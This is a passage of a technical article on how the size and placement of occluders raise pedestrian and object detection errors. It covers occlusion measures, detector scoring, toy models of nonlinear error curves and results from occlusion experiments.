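# How the size of an occluder changes errors in pedestrian and object recognition

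## What partial occlusion is and how it is measured

In computer vision, occlusion occurs when one object blocks the camera's view of another. For example, when a pedestrian waits to cross behind a parked car, the bonnet can hide their legs and hips, so the camera of an approaching vehicle records only their head, shoulders and chest. The car is the occluder and the pedestrian is the target. The occlusion is partial because some of the target is still visible. The occlusion fraction is the share of the target that the occluder hides, and it ranges from 0% when the target is in plain view to 100% when it is fully occluded.

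Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars rely on software that finds people in camera images, and this software makes more mistakes when less of a person is visible. Researchers measure how many more mistakes it makes and whether errors rise in proportion to the hidden area or faster. To interpret their results, readers need to know what the researchers mean by "half hidden" and what they count as an error, because neither has a single agreed definition.

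Partial occlusion is common. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues labelled 250,000 frames of video from a car driving through the Los Angeles area and found that about 70% of the pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame. The feet and legs are usually hidden first, probably because most things that block a view stand on the ground. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect pedestrian detection, gives the typical example of people behind vehicles whose heads and upper bodies are all that show.

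Several other effects also remove part of a person from an image, and some authors call them occlusion too. In truncation, part of the target lies outside the frame, although nothing blocks the view of it. Test designers treat truncation in incompatible ways. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) labels it separately from occlusion. Dollár and colleagues leave truncated people out of the scoring, while *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) counts the area beyond the frame as if the surroundings had hidden it.

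Self-occlusion occurs when one part of the body covers another, such as when a person in profile hides their own far arm. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* that most datasets ignore it. Dirt on the lens is a different problem. In *Occluded nuScenes*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) use "camera occlusion" to mean simulated dirt, water, scratches and haze added to the images of an existing driving dataset. They set the severity of the dirt and water by opacity, from 0.1 to 0.3. These levels measure how murky the image is rather than how much of a pedestrian is hidden, so the results are not directly comparable with those for foreground occluders.

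One pedestrian hiding another is also foreground occlusion, but Feifel and colleagues rightly separate crowds from cars, plants and signs. When the occluder and target are both people, the detector has to tell two overlapping bodies apart as well as handle the missing parts.

### From physical size to hidden area

How much of a person an occluder hides depends on its size and on how far it and the person are from the camera, so a large occluder may hide little and a thin one can hide most of a person. Under the pinhole relation, which Dollár and colleagues use for pedestrian height, an object's size in the image equals its real size times the camera's focal length, divided by its distance. An occluder of width w metres at distance a therefore has an image width of f × w/a, where f is the focal length, and at a greater distance b it hides a strip w × b/a metres wide. The focal length cancels,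 so neither zoom nor a sharper sensor changes the share of the person that is hidden.

If a pole 0.10 m wide stands 5 m from the camera and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide stands at 20 m, the pole hides a strip of the pedestrian 0.10 × 20/5 = 0.40 m wide, or 80% of their width. The same pole at 15 m hides 0.13 m, or 27%. These figures assume the pole is squarely in front of the pedestrian; one that overlaps only the pedestrian's edge hides less.

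The share hidden also changes as the vehicle drives forward. Suppose the pole is 15 m away and the pedestrian is 5 m behind it. After the vehicle has covered 10 m, the distances are 5 m and 10 m, and the pole hides 0.20 m, or 40%, of the pedestrian. Three metres further on, it hides 0.35 m, or 70%. An error rate at "40% hidden" therefore does not correspond to a particular occluder size unless the distances are also given. Most experiments vary the fraction hidden without accounting for the occluder's physical size.

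When an occluder covers the target from below, the amount hidden also depends on the camera's height. Suppose the camera is 1.4 m above the road and the bonnet of a parked car, 10 m away, is 1.0 m high. The line of sight over the bonnet meets a pedestrian one metre behind it at a height of 0.96 m. The bonnet therefore hides 55% of a 1.75 m adult's height and 87% of a 1.10 m child's. A van 2 m high in the same place hides both completely.

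### Three measures of the occlusion fraction

The most literal measure of occlusion is the fraction of a target's pixels that the occluder hides. Calculating it requires the number of pixels that would be visible without the occluder, which can't be counted in an ordinary street photograph. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) solved this by rendering 573 driving-simulator scenes with and without occluders and comparing the pixel counts for 3,293 pedestrians. Gilroy and colleagues instead pasted occluders over photographs of fully visible people and measured the area that remained visible. Both methods are exact in principle, but they depend on artificial scenes or artificial occluders.

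Most dataset builders use boxes to measure occlusion in real street images. Dollár and colleagues had annotators draw two rectangles for each occluded pedestrian: a visible box around the part that shows, and a full-extent box around the whole body. Annotators estimated the hidden part by eye. The occlusion fraction is one minus the ratio of the visible box's area to the full-extent box's area. Rectangles are quick to draw but fit some occluders badly. When a diagonal object left a visible region that an upright box couldn't represent, the team recorded 0% occlusion.

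*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), a widely used set of labelled street images, made the full-extent box more uniform. An annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the point midway between the feet, and software adds a box whose width is always 0.41 times its height. The visible box is the tightest one around the pixels that show. The paper's "occlusion ratio" divides visible area by full area, so strictly it is the visible share. Because the full-extent box has fixed proportions, a person in plain view can be counted as partly occluded. For example, a person 1.75 m tall gets a full-extent box about 0.72 m wide. If that person is unobstructed but only 0.5 m wide, the visible box fills 70% of the full one, so the calculated occlusion fraction is 30%.

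Gilroy and colleagues proposed body surface area as a third measure, to take human guesswork out of the labels. It works in four steps.

1. A neural network marks 17 keypoints on the body, among them the nose, shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and ankles, and gives each a visibility score.
2. Software discards keypoints whose score falls below a threshold. In the first version of the method, Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification using Keypoint Detection and 2D Body Surface Area*, set it at 0.15.
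3. A different network outlines the pixels that belong to the person, called the person mask. A keypoint outside the mask counts as hidden, whatever its score. This check catches cases in which the first network places a joint where an occluder really is.
4. The remaining keypoints decide which body parts count as visible, and the areas of those parts add up to the visible share.

The areas come from a version of the "rule of nines" adapted to a body seen from one side. Doctors use the rule to estimate how much of a patient's skin a burn covers.

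| Body part | Keypoints that must show | Share of body area |
|---|---|---|
| Head | nose, an eye or an ear | 9% |
| Upper torso | both shoulders | 18% |
| Lower torso | both hips | 18% |
| Each upper arm | shoulder and elbow | 4.5% |
| Each lower arm | elbow and wrist | 4.5% |
| Each upper leg | hip and knee | 9% |
| Each lower leg | knee and ankle | 9% |

The shares add up to 99%, and the original rule gives the last 1% to the groin. Each part is counted either whole or not at all, so the measure changes in jumps. Hiding one shoulder removes the upper torso and one upper arm, which total 22.5 percentage points, and hiding one hip removes 27 points.

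The pole from the earlier example shows how much the measures can differ. The pedestrian faces the camera with feet apart and arms slightly away from the sides, and the pole hides a strip 0.13 m wide from head to foot. In one image, the pole runs down the middle of the body. In the other, it is slightly to one side and covers one shoulder, hip, knee and ankle, but the elbow and hand are still visible beyond it.

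| Measure | Pole down the middle | Pole to one side |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (body treated as a rectangle) | about 27% | about 27% |
| Visible box against a hand-drawn full-extent box | 0% | 0% |
| Body surface area | 0% | 58.5% |

The visible box does not shrink in either image, because parts of the body show on both sides of the pole. The surface-area method records no occlusion for the central pole, which can pass between the joints, but records more than half the body as occluded for the other pole. For a person in profile, the surface-area method records occlusion because the far shoulder is out of sight, whereas the pixel measure gives 0% because no foreground object hides any part of the body.

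Thin poles are a hard case, but Gilroy and colleagues report that, overall, their estimates for 200 images with pasted occluders were closer to the pixel count than those from the CityPersons boxes. They also found that the method can fail when an occluder splits a person into pieces, because the networks sometimes detect several people or miss the part that looks detached. All three measures should give similar results when an occluder hides the body evenly from the feet up. Still, two studies that both report "50% occluded" may have tested quite different images, and datasets also differ in the categories they base on these measures.

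### How a detector turns an image into scored boxes

A detector is a neural network trained on images in which people have boxed and labelled the objects. For each new image, it returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes how two common families of detector produce these boxes. The network first converts the pixels into features, which are numerical summaries of the shapes and textures in each region. It then lays a dense grid of candidate boxes over the image. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN filters these down to about 1,000 promising candidates, while RetinaNet keeps all 163,206. One component adjusts the edges of each candidate to fit the object, and another scores the candidate for every class and for "background".

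The detector then drops every box whose score falls below the confidence threshold. Because many of the remaining boxes usually land on the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily. In a crowd, this can also delete the correct box for a person standing behind another, because that box may overlap the front person's box so much that the detector treats it as a duplicate. Some newer designs do not need this deletion step, such as the DETR detectors tested in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026).

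A miss rate is close to meaningless without its confidence threshold, because the threshold can determine whether a detection counts. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, ran two detectors on the same picture of an occluded pedestrian. Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 0.88. SSD, a faster design, returned 84 boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 0.22. SSD would therefore find this pedestrian at the threshold of 0.20 that Vassilev and colleagues used, but miss them at the 0.3 that Miller and colleagues used.

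### Misses, false positives and the scores built on them

Detectors are scored by comparing their boxes with the ones annotators drew. The usual measure is box overlap, also called intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class, has an overlap of more than 0.5 with the annotated box, and is the only detection matched to that target. An annotated target without a correct detection is a miss, or false negative, and a detection without a matching target is a false positive.

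Suppose 100 images contain 200 pedestrians, and a detector returns 210 boxes, of which 150 are correct. It missed 50 pedestrians, a miss rate of 25%. The other 60 boxes are false positives, or 0.6 per image. Precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 71%, and recall, the share of pedestrians found, is 75%. Lowering the confidence threshold would normally raise recall and add false positives.

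Since one threshold gives only one point on that trade-off, researchers summarise performance across a range of thresholds. The log-average miss rate of Dollár and colleagues averages the miss rate, on a logarithmic scale, at nine settings between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. They prefer it for cars because a vehicle can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms per image, regardless of how many pedestrians are present. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, so a higher figure is better. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolbox for diagnosing detector errors, describes average precision for a single overlap requirement. A stricter version, common in general object detection, averages this figure over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95.

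An object can count as missed even when the detector puts a box on or near it. Miller and colleagues sorted the objects that Faster R-CNN missed in a large collection of everyday photographs. About 47% had no detection close to them, and about 42% had a box on or near them that was in the wrong place, sometimes with the wrong class as well. When they examined the network, they found that the most common cause was that the detector had scored a well-placed candidate box as background. They did not sort the objects by occlusion, so the proportions may differ for people behind cars.

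Box placement matters more under occlusion because Dollár and colleagues, like most who followed them, compare each detection with a box around the person's full extent, including the hidden part. If a parked car hides 38% of a pedestrian's box and a detector outlines only the visible part, the overlap is 0.62. This passes the usual requirement of 0.5, so the miss rate does not reflect the missing legs. Under the stricter average precision, the same box passes three of the ten overlap requirements and fails seven. Once half of the full box is hidden, even a perfect outline of the visible part no longer exceeds 0.5, and the detection is scored as both a miss and a false positive even though it is on a real person. An error curve for such a detector would jump at 50% occlusion because of the scoring rule alone.

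Detectors trained on full-extent boxes mostly avoid this problem. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that on KITTI, a German driving dataset, the ratio of predicted to annotated height was typically 0.99 to 1.00 at every level of occlusion. However, 15% of the boxes for largely hidden pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible ones. Boxes this short are probably more common than these figures suggest, because the comparison includes only detections that had passed the overlap test.

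A box that is too short also makes a pedestrian seem farther away when a system estimates distance from apparent height. The system divides by the height of the box, so a box 10% too short places a pedestrian who is 20 m away at about 22 m. This error is dangerous because the vehicle overestimates how much room it has to stop. Scores based on overlap alone don't measure this distance error.

If a detector labels a half-hidden pedestrian as a bicycle, a pedestrian test records a miss, just as if the detector had found nothing. The vehicle may still slow down for a bicycle, but it may also predict the wrong movement. Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn that confusing a pedestrian with a stationary object can lead to an unsuitable manoeuvre. They say that an outright miss means no reaction to a real hazard, a misplaced box means a misjudged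 distance, and a false positive can mean braking for nothing. Feifel and colleagues argue that a false positive disturbs a driving system less if the box is merely the wrong size or slightly off a real pedestrian than if it is a "ghost" with no person near it. The log-average miss rate counts both equally.

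## Why errors can grow faster than the hidden area

An error curve plots a detector's error rate against the occlusion fraction. If errors grew in proportion to the hidden area, the curve would be a straight line, and hiding each further tenth of the target would add the same number of misses. A nonlinear curve can take several shapes. Misses may stay rare until a third or half of the target is hidden and then climb steeply. They may then level off, giving an S-shape, and any steep rise must eventually do so because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. If recognition depends on one fragile feature, the curve can instead jump as soon as the occluder touches the target and then flatten.

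To tell these shapes apart, researchers need error rates at many levels of occlusion, including levels above 70%, where an S-shaped curve flattens. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, sorted photographs with real occluders into three groups: nothing hidden, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. Three such broad groups can show that errors rise faster as more of the object is hidden, but not where the faster rise begins or whether it ends.

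Each level also needs enough targets. With 50 targets, the smallest miss rate above zero is 2%, so a true rise from 0.1% to 1% would probably not show up. Targets at different levels should otherwise be alike. If the heavily hidden pedestrians in a dataset also stand farther from the camera, their distance will make the curve steeper.

### How the choice of score changes the shape

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a pass-or-fail score can make gradual change look sudden. They studied how language models improve with size, but the arithmetic also applies to occlusion. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability q, and only a fully correct answer counts. If the digits are independent, the score is q⁵. As q rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.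 When the researchers counted wrong symbols instead, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also produced sudden jumps in image models' scores by replacing a smooth measure with a pass-or-fail one.

Some jumps remain under a different scoring method. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared language models that differed only in their random starting points, and found that their results on addition fell into separate clusters under both an exact-match score and a continuous error score.

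A miss is a pass-or-fail score, so a bend in the miss rate does not show that anything inside the detector changed abruptly. Plotting the confidence and box overlap of the same detections would help show whether something did. The two thresholds behind a miss also differ in practical importance. The 0.5 overlap requirement exists only in the test, and a vehicle may well brake for a box that fails it. The confidence threshold is usually part of the driving system, so a jump in misses that it causes is a real loss of detections on the road.

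### Redundant features and a six-part model

The visible parts of a target often provide overlapping information. A head and shoulders may be enough to identify a pedestrian, and so may a torso and two legs. Hiding one part therefore has little effect on recognition while others remain visible, but once few are left, hiding another can make the target unrecognizable.

A toy model makes this concrete. It is an illustration and does not describe any real detector. A target has six parts, and each is hidden independently with probability p, the occlusion fraction. The detector recognises the target if at least three parts are visible, so it misses when zero, one or two are. The binomial formula gives the probability of each case:

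miss rate = p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p) + 15p⁴(1 − p)²

The numbers 1, 6 and 15 are how many ways zero, one or two parts can stay visible. At p = 0.3, the three terms are 0.0007, 0.0102 and 0.0595, which add up to about 7%.

| Occlusion fraction | Miss rate in the toy model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 90% | 98% |

The curve is S-shaped and steepest when 60% of the target is hidden, where each further percentage point of occlusion adds about two points to the miss rate. The miss rate stays below a straight line from 0% to 100% until about 65% of the target is hidden, and is above it after that.

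The miss rate depends heavily on how many parts the detector needs. If any one of the six were enough, the miss rate at 50% occlusion would be p⁶, or 1.6%. If the detector needed all six, it would already miss 47% of targets at 10% occlusion.

Printed markers, which help robots and drones work out their position, come close to both extremes. Standard ArUco markers depend on an unbroken square outline. In *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026), their detection rate fell rapidly when random noise covered only 5% to 10% of the image, whereas a redundant design was still found in every trial at 30%. In *BlobBoards* (2026), a solid occluder covering 10% of a marker broke the square outline, but a marker made of many blobs lost only the blobs it covered.

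Engineers build redundancy into markers, whereas a neural network acquires it in training, and the amount varies between designs. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) compared two image classifiers of similar size after deleting half of the image content. DeiT-S, a transformer that divides the image into patches, was still right 70% of the time. ResNet50, an older convolutional design, was right 0.1% of the time. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) found that models combining language with such an image transformer also performed fairly well. These tests removed patches of the whole image, including the background, so the 50% doesn't measure how much of the object was hidden.

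### Why one solid occluder breaks the model

The six-part model assumes that each part is hidden independently of the others. That is roughly true of scattered leaves but not of a parked car, which hides neighbouring parts together.

Suppose the six parts are stacked from the feet up and a car covers them from below. At 50% hidden, the car always covers just the lower three parts, so the detector never misses. Once the car also covers the fourth part, at 67%, the detector always misses. The miss rate therefore jumps from 0 to 100% instead of rising along an S-shaped curve. In the independent version, the 34% miss rate at 50% hidden comes entirely from images in which four or more parts happened to be hidden.

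Errors can also grow in proportion to the hidden area when parts of the target tend to be hidden together. If a wide pillar hides the whole target with probability p and otherwise hides none of it, the average hidden fraction and the average miss rate are both p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a related effect in repeated attempts at a problem. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but real attempts tend to share mistakes, so that chance often falls more slowly.

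Errors can also depend on which part is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that hidden leg joints raised the miss rate more than hidden facial features did. People with hidden legs may also have had more of their bodies covered, and an eye can be out of sight because the person is facing away, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of each part. Still, it suggests that two solid occluders of equal area can have different effects depending on where they fall. Even with a solid occluder, errors can start to rise faster once enough of the object is hidden. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026), a model that estimates which way an object faces lost accuracy slowly until a black rectangle covered about 40% of the object's box, and sharply beyond 50%.

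### A gradual fall in confidence and a sudden miss

A confidence threshold can make the miss rate grow faster than the hidden area even when the score falls at a constant rate. Suppose a fully visible target scores 0.9 and the score drops by 0.08 for each additional 10% of the target that is hidden. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds every target until half is hidden and misses every target after that. Real scores vary between targets. If they are normally distributed around this line with a standard deviation of 0.1, the miss rate is 5% at 30% hidden, 21% at 40%, 50% at 50% and 79% at 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would move the point where the detector misses half the targets from 50% hidden to 75%.

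*Beyond Overall Accuracy* suggests that many misses occur because a correct box scores below the confidence threshold. One general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, missed 5.9% of all pedestrians when every box counted regardless of score, but 31.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. Most of the people missed at these two thresholds therefore had a well-placed box with a low score. As the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the difference in miss rate between people with a hidden left ankle and those with a visible one grew from 33 to 39 percentage points.

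However, a detector's confidence can remain steady while its target becomes hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) reports a test in which a food item was placed behind a wall of similar items in a robot simulator. The target was visible in every scene with three items in front of it but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. The average confidence score of OWLv2, which detects objects named in a text prompt, fell from 0.12 to 0.04. The score of Grounding DINO, another detector of this type, stayed at about 0.40, and it still reported the target in 92% of the most crowded scenes. In those scenes, none of its confident boxes was on the target, and most were probably on a neighbouring item.

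He recorded only the highest-scoring box in each scene, so he could have missed a low-scoring box on the hidden item. The flat score therefore does not rule out a threshold effect for individual targets. A test of this mechanism has to track the score of the box on the target, especially in a crowd, where a visible person can produce a high score while the person behind goes undetected.

### Occluder features that mix with the target's

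An occluder hides some of the target's edges, colours and textures and adds its own to the image. A detector typically classifies a rectangular region using features that also depend on pixels outside it. When a car partly hides a pedestrian, the detector may therefore rely partly on the car's appearance to decide whether the region contains a pedestrian.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) gives an early example in which the YOLOv3 detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. Also blanking the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed the label to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". The cat's own pixels were the same throughout, so the errors came from its surroundings.

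In their main experiments, the researchers cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the scene in small steps. The detector sometimes missed an elephant pasted into a living room, and once labelled it a chair. The results for other objects changed too, including some that the elephant did not touch. A cup and a book were no longer detected, and a chair was relabelled as a couch.

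The team then measured the effect in 29 images. They counted a position as affected if the old and new boxes no longer matched with an average overlap of at least 0.5. The pasted object affected the original detections in 20.6% of positions. When the researchers excluded positions where it covered an original detection, the figure was 4.5%.

The detectors date from 2018, and the pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges and often made unlikely scenes. The researchers saw similar effects when they copied an object to another place in its own photograph, so unfamiliar combinations of objects do not fully explain the results. They suspected that mixed features caused most of the changes, but noted that the detectors often coped well with partial occlusion. They did not report errors at successive levels of cover, so the experiment does not show how errors change as more of an object is hidden.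 It does show that errors can depend on the occluder's presence as well as on the area it hides.

A scene without the occluder is not a complete control, so researchers also need a scene in which the occluder is beside the target and hides none of it. He ran a version of this control by arranging the food items in a ring that left the target in view. The share of scenes in which Grounding DINO detected the target still fell from 100% to about 40% as the ring grew.

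Mixing may also depend on how finely the occluder is divided. A transformer that works on patches of 4 by 4 pixels can ignore a patch that the occluder fills and use the clean ones. If single-pixel dots scattered over the image hide the same area, almost every patch contains some occluder. Kassaw and colleagues propose this as a reason why their best classifier trailed human viewers by more with finely scattered occluders than with solid ones of equal area.

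Researchers can measure the loss of information on its own by hiding parts of an object without adding sharp edges. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* describes one way to do this, using soft-edged blobs. Comparing error rates for these blobs and for hard-edged occluders of the same area would give an estimate of how much interference adds. Interference could steepen different parts of the error curve. Even a small occluder can mislead a detector, which would steepen the beginning, while a large one may outweigh the remaining evidence and steepen the middle.

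### The removal of overlapping boxes

When two pedestrians' boxes are the same size and offset only sideways, and the front box covers a share h of the rear box, their overlap (intersection over union) is h/(2 − h). The overlap is 0.33 at h = 50% and reaches 0.5 at h = 67%. A detector that deletes boxes as duplicates above an overlap of 0.5 therefore keeps both boxes until about two-thirds of the rear box is covered. Beyond that point, it deletes the rear person's box, or the front person's if the rear box has the higher score.

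Changing the deletion limit does not solve the problem. *NMS by Representative Region* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2020) explains that a low limit deletes people who stand close together, while a high one leaves many duplicates as false positives. Its method predicts an extra box for each person's visible part and compares those boxes instead, because they overlap less than full-body boxes. *NMS-Loss* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2021) penalised the detector in training whenever this step deleted a correct box. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) replaced the fixed rule with a trained network. For heavily occluded people in crowd videos, the network's average precision was 7.3 points higher than the best fixed rule's.

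All three are evidence that the deletion step causes some misses in crowds. The deletion step cannot explain why a detector misses a lone pedestrian behind a car, because it usually compares only boxes of the same class. Tests that pool these two situations will mix the two error curves, unless they use labels like those of Feifel and colleagues, which also mark pedestrians hidden by both people and objects.

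### Few heavily hidden examples in training

Detectors learn from examples, and many image collections contain few heavily hidden targets. Chandler and Mingolla (2016), in *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this scarcity in two standard image sets to the way people choose pictures. They built a set with more occlusion and found that an ordinary network's accuracy fell rapidly to chance as occlusion increased. Training on occluded images slowed the decline, but accuracy was still poor when most of the object was hidden. Missing examples explain part of the rise in errors. The rest may reflect lost information, although the network did much better when extra processing first filled in the hidden areas.

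Researchers disagree about how much training on occluded images helps. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (King, Leeds and colleagues, 2025) reports its best results from training on a mixture of occluded and unoccluded images. Kassaw and colleagues trained only on unoccluded images, citing earlier work that had found no benefit from adding occluded ones, so their results cannot show how much of the decline better training data would remove.

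The gap in miss rate between hidden and visible people can shrink even when a detector gets worse overall. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, further training on street images reduced YOLOv12-S's left-ankle gap from 33 to 21 points at a threshold of 0.25. But the overall miss rate rose from 20% to 23%, so the detector must have missed more of the people whose left ankles were visible.

### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

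Researchers cannot infer a curve's cause from its shape, because the six-part model and the confidence threshold both produce an S-shape, and several mechanisms can act at once. A better test is to keep the hidden share constant and change something else.

| Mechanism | Change to make | Result if the mechanism is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant features | Swap which parts are hidden so that one more informative part shows | Large recovery when few informative parts were visible, almost none when many were |
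| Confidence threshold | Lower the threshold | The steep rise moves to higher occlusion, while the score of the box on the target falls smoothly |
| Mixed features | Change the occluder's texture or edges but not its outline | Errors change although the hidden area does not, and some remain when the occluder is only beside the target |
| Removal of overlapping boxes | Replace the person in front with an object of the same outline | Misses fall, and the detector's list before deletion contains the correct box |
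| Few hidden examples in training | Retrain with more heavily hidden targets and the same total number of images | Errors fall mainly at the levels of occlusion that the new examples cover |

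## Experiments that cover more of an object step by step

Street photographs rarely show the same pedestrian at several levels of occlusion, so an error curve based on these photographs mixes the effect of occlusion with differences in distance, lighting and pose. Researchers can avoid this by covering more and more of an object that is fully visible in the original photograph. The rest of the picture stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the cover. Most of these experiments use vehicles, signs and household goods instead of pedestrians. They vary the share of the object covered, not the occluder's physical size.

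### A black rectangle over the object's box

*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (June 2026) tested nine levels of occlusion on PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of 12 kinds of object, including cars, chairs, bottles and aeroplanes, with each object labelled by the direction it faces. The researchers placed a black rectangle inside each object's bounding box and enlarged it in steps until it covered 80% of the box.

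The model received a crop of the object and had to estimate the object's orientation relative to the camera. An answer counted as correct if it was within 30 degrees of the true orientation. The score does not measure whether the model recognised the class, since a model could recognise a chair but fail the test because it could not tell the chair's front from its back.

The paper states the accuracy at five of the nine levels.

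| Share of the box covered | Correct within 30° | Points lost per ten points of cover, since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% | – |
| 40% | 74.8% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 70.8% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 44.0% | 13.4 |
| 80% | 20.4% | 23.6 |

The error rate rose from 20% to 80% over the range of coverage tested, with most of the increase coming after half the object was covered. At half coverage the error rate was 29%, whereas a steady rise would have put it at 57%. Increasing coverage from 70% to 80% reduced accuracy about 19 times as much as an average ten-point increase below 40%.

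The curve was still falling at 80%, but it could not fall much further. For an object with a distinct front, a model that got the upright direction right and guessed the heading at random would be within 30 degrees one time in six, or 17%. The model scored 20.4%, which is probably not much better than that.

The model's design helps explain the flat beginning. For each pixel of the object, the model predicts the matching point on the surface of an imaginary cube. A procedure called RANSAC then tries many orientations, keeps the one that fits the most matches and discards the matches that don't fit it. Bad matches from the black area do little harm as long as enough good ones remain. The six-part model has the same kind of redundancy.

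The researchers attribute the model's tolerance of moderate occlusion to RANSAC and to its training. For the last 90% of training, they gave each image a 50% chance of having one or two patches pasted over it, each covering 5% to 30% of the crop. Two patches cover at most 60% of the crop, so the steep part of the curve begins roughly where the training examples end. The sweep therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from the lack of heavily occluded training examples rather than from the information hidden by the occluder.

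### Why the same model did better behind pasted people and plants

The researchers also tested the model on OccludedPASCAL3D+, in which cut-outs from other photographs cover the same objects. The cut-outs follow a method from *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020), whose occluders include people, animals and plants. Accuracy was 79.5% with 20% to 40% of the object hidden, 75.4% with 40% to 60%, and 63.0% with 60% to 80%. It was lower in the sweep, at 44.0% when the rectangle covered 70% of the box.

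The width of the ranges does not explain this gap. Even if accuracy in the sweep had been as high at 60% cover as at 50%, it would average only 45% across 60%, 70% and 80% cover.

A likelier reason is that the two tests measure occlusion as shares of different areas. The OccludedPASCAL3D+ levels are shares of the object's own area, while the sweep's levels are shares of its box, which also contains background, especially in the corners. If the object is an oval that touches all four sides of its box, and the rectangle is centred and has the same proportions as the box, the rectangle hides a larger share of the oval than of the box.

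| Share of the box covered | Share of the oval hidden | Accuracy in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 64% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 85% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 92% | 20.4% |

On this scale, the two tests nearly agree. With about half the object hidden, accuracy is 74.8% in the sweep and 75.4% on OccludedPASCAL3D+. With 60% to 80% hidden, accuracy on OccludedPASCAL3D+ is 63.0%, which falls between the sweep's results at 64% and 85% hidden. The sharp drop "beyond 50%" may therefore begin only when about two-thirds of the object is hidden.

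This conversion assumes the rectangle is centered in the box, but the paper does not specify its position. A rectangle in a corner would cover more background and less of the object. Shape may also matter, because irregular cut-outs can leave several separate parts of an object visible, while one large rectangle removes everything in the middle.

### How the model and the score change the curve

Other models produced very different curves on OccludedPASCAL3D+. Orient Anything V2, which was trained specifically to judge orientation, fell only 5.9 points, from 76.5% on fully visible objects to 70.6% at the heaviest occlusion level. It had the advantages of larger input images and training data that overlapped with PASCAL3D+. A version of its predecessor without that overlap fell from 71.0% to 48.0%.

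Older networks declined much sooner. *NeMo* (2021) introduced a pose model designed to cope with occlusion and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50 network on the same three levels. The ordinary network's results show how much the scoring rule can affect the shape of a curve.

| Object hidden | Correct within 30° | Correct within 10° | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.1% | 44.6% | 11.7° |
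| 20–40% | 70.4% | 25.3% | 17.9° |
| 40–60% | 52.8% | 14.5% | 30.4° |
| 60–80% | 37.8% | 6.7% | 46.4° |

If we take the midpoint of each occlusion range, the network's accuracy under the 30-degree rule fell roughly linearly, by 5.9, 8.8 and 7.5 points per ten points of occlusion. Under the 10-degree rule, accuracy fell fastest at first, by 6.4, then 5.4, then 3.9 points. By contrast, the median error grew faster as more of the object was hidden, by 2.1, then 6.3, then 8.0 degrees.

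All three columns describe the same predictions. With nothing hidden, the median error was already slightly above 10 degrees, so many correct answers were close to that limit and a small disturbance could push them over it. The 30-degree limit leaves more room for error. A claim that errors "accelerate" with occlusion should therefore include the type of score as well as the model.

### Traffic signs covered at random or from below

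The orientation tests have numerical answers, but recognition often requires interpreting what an object means. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text, to explain 30 British traffic signs. They covered 0%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% of each sign image. One version placed a solid block at a random position, and the other covered the sign from the bottom edge upwards, as a vehicle directly in front might.

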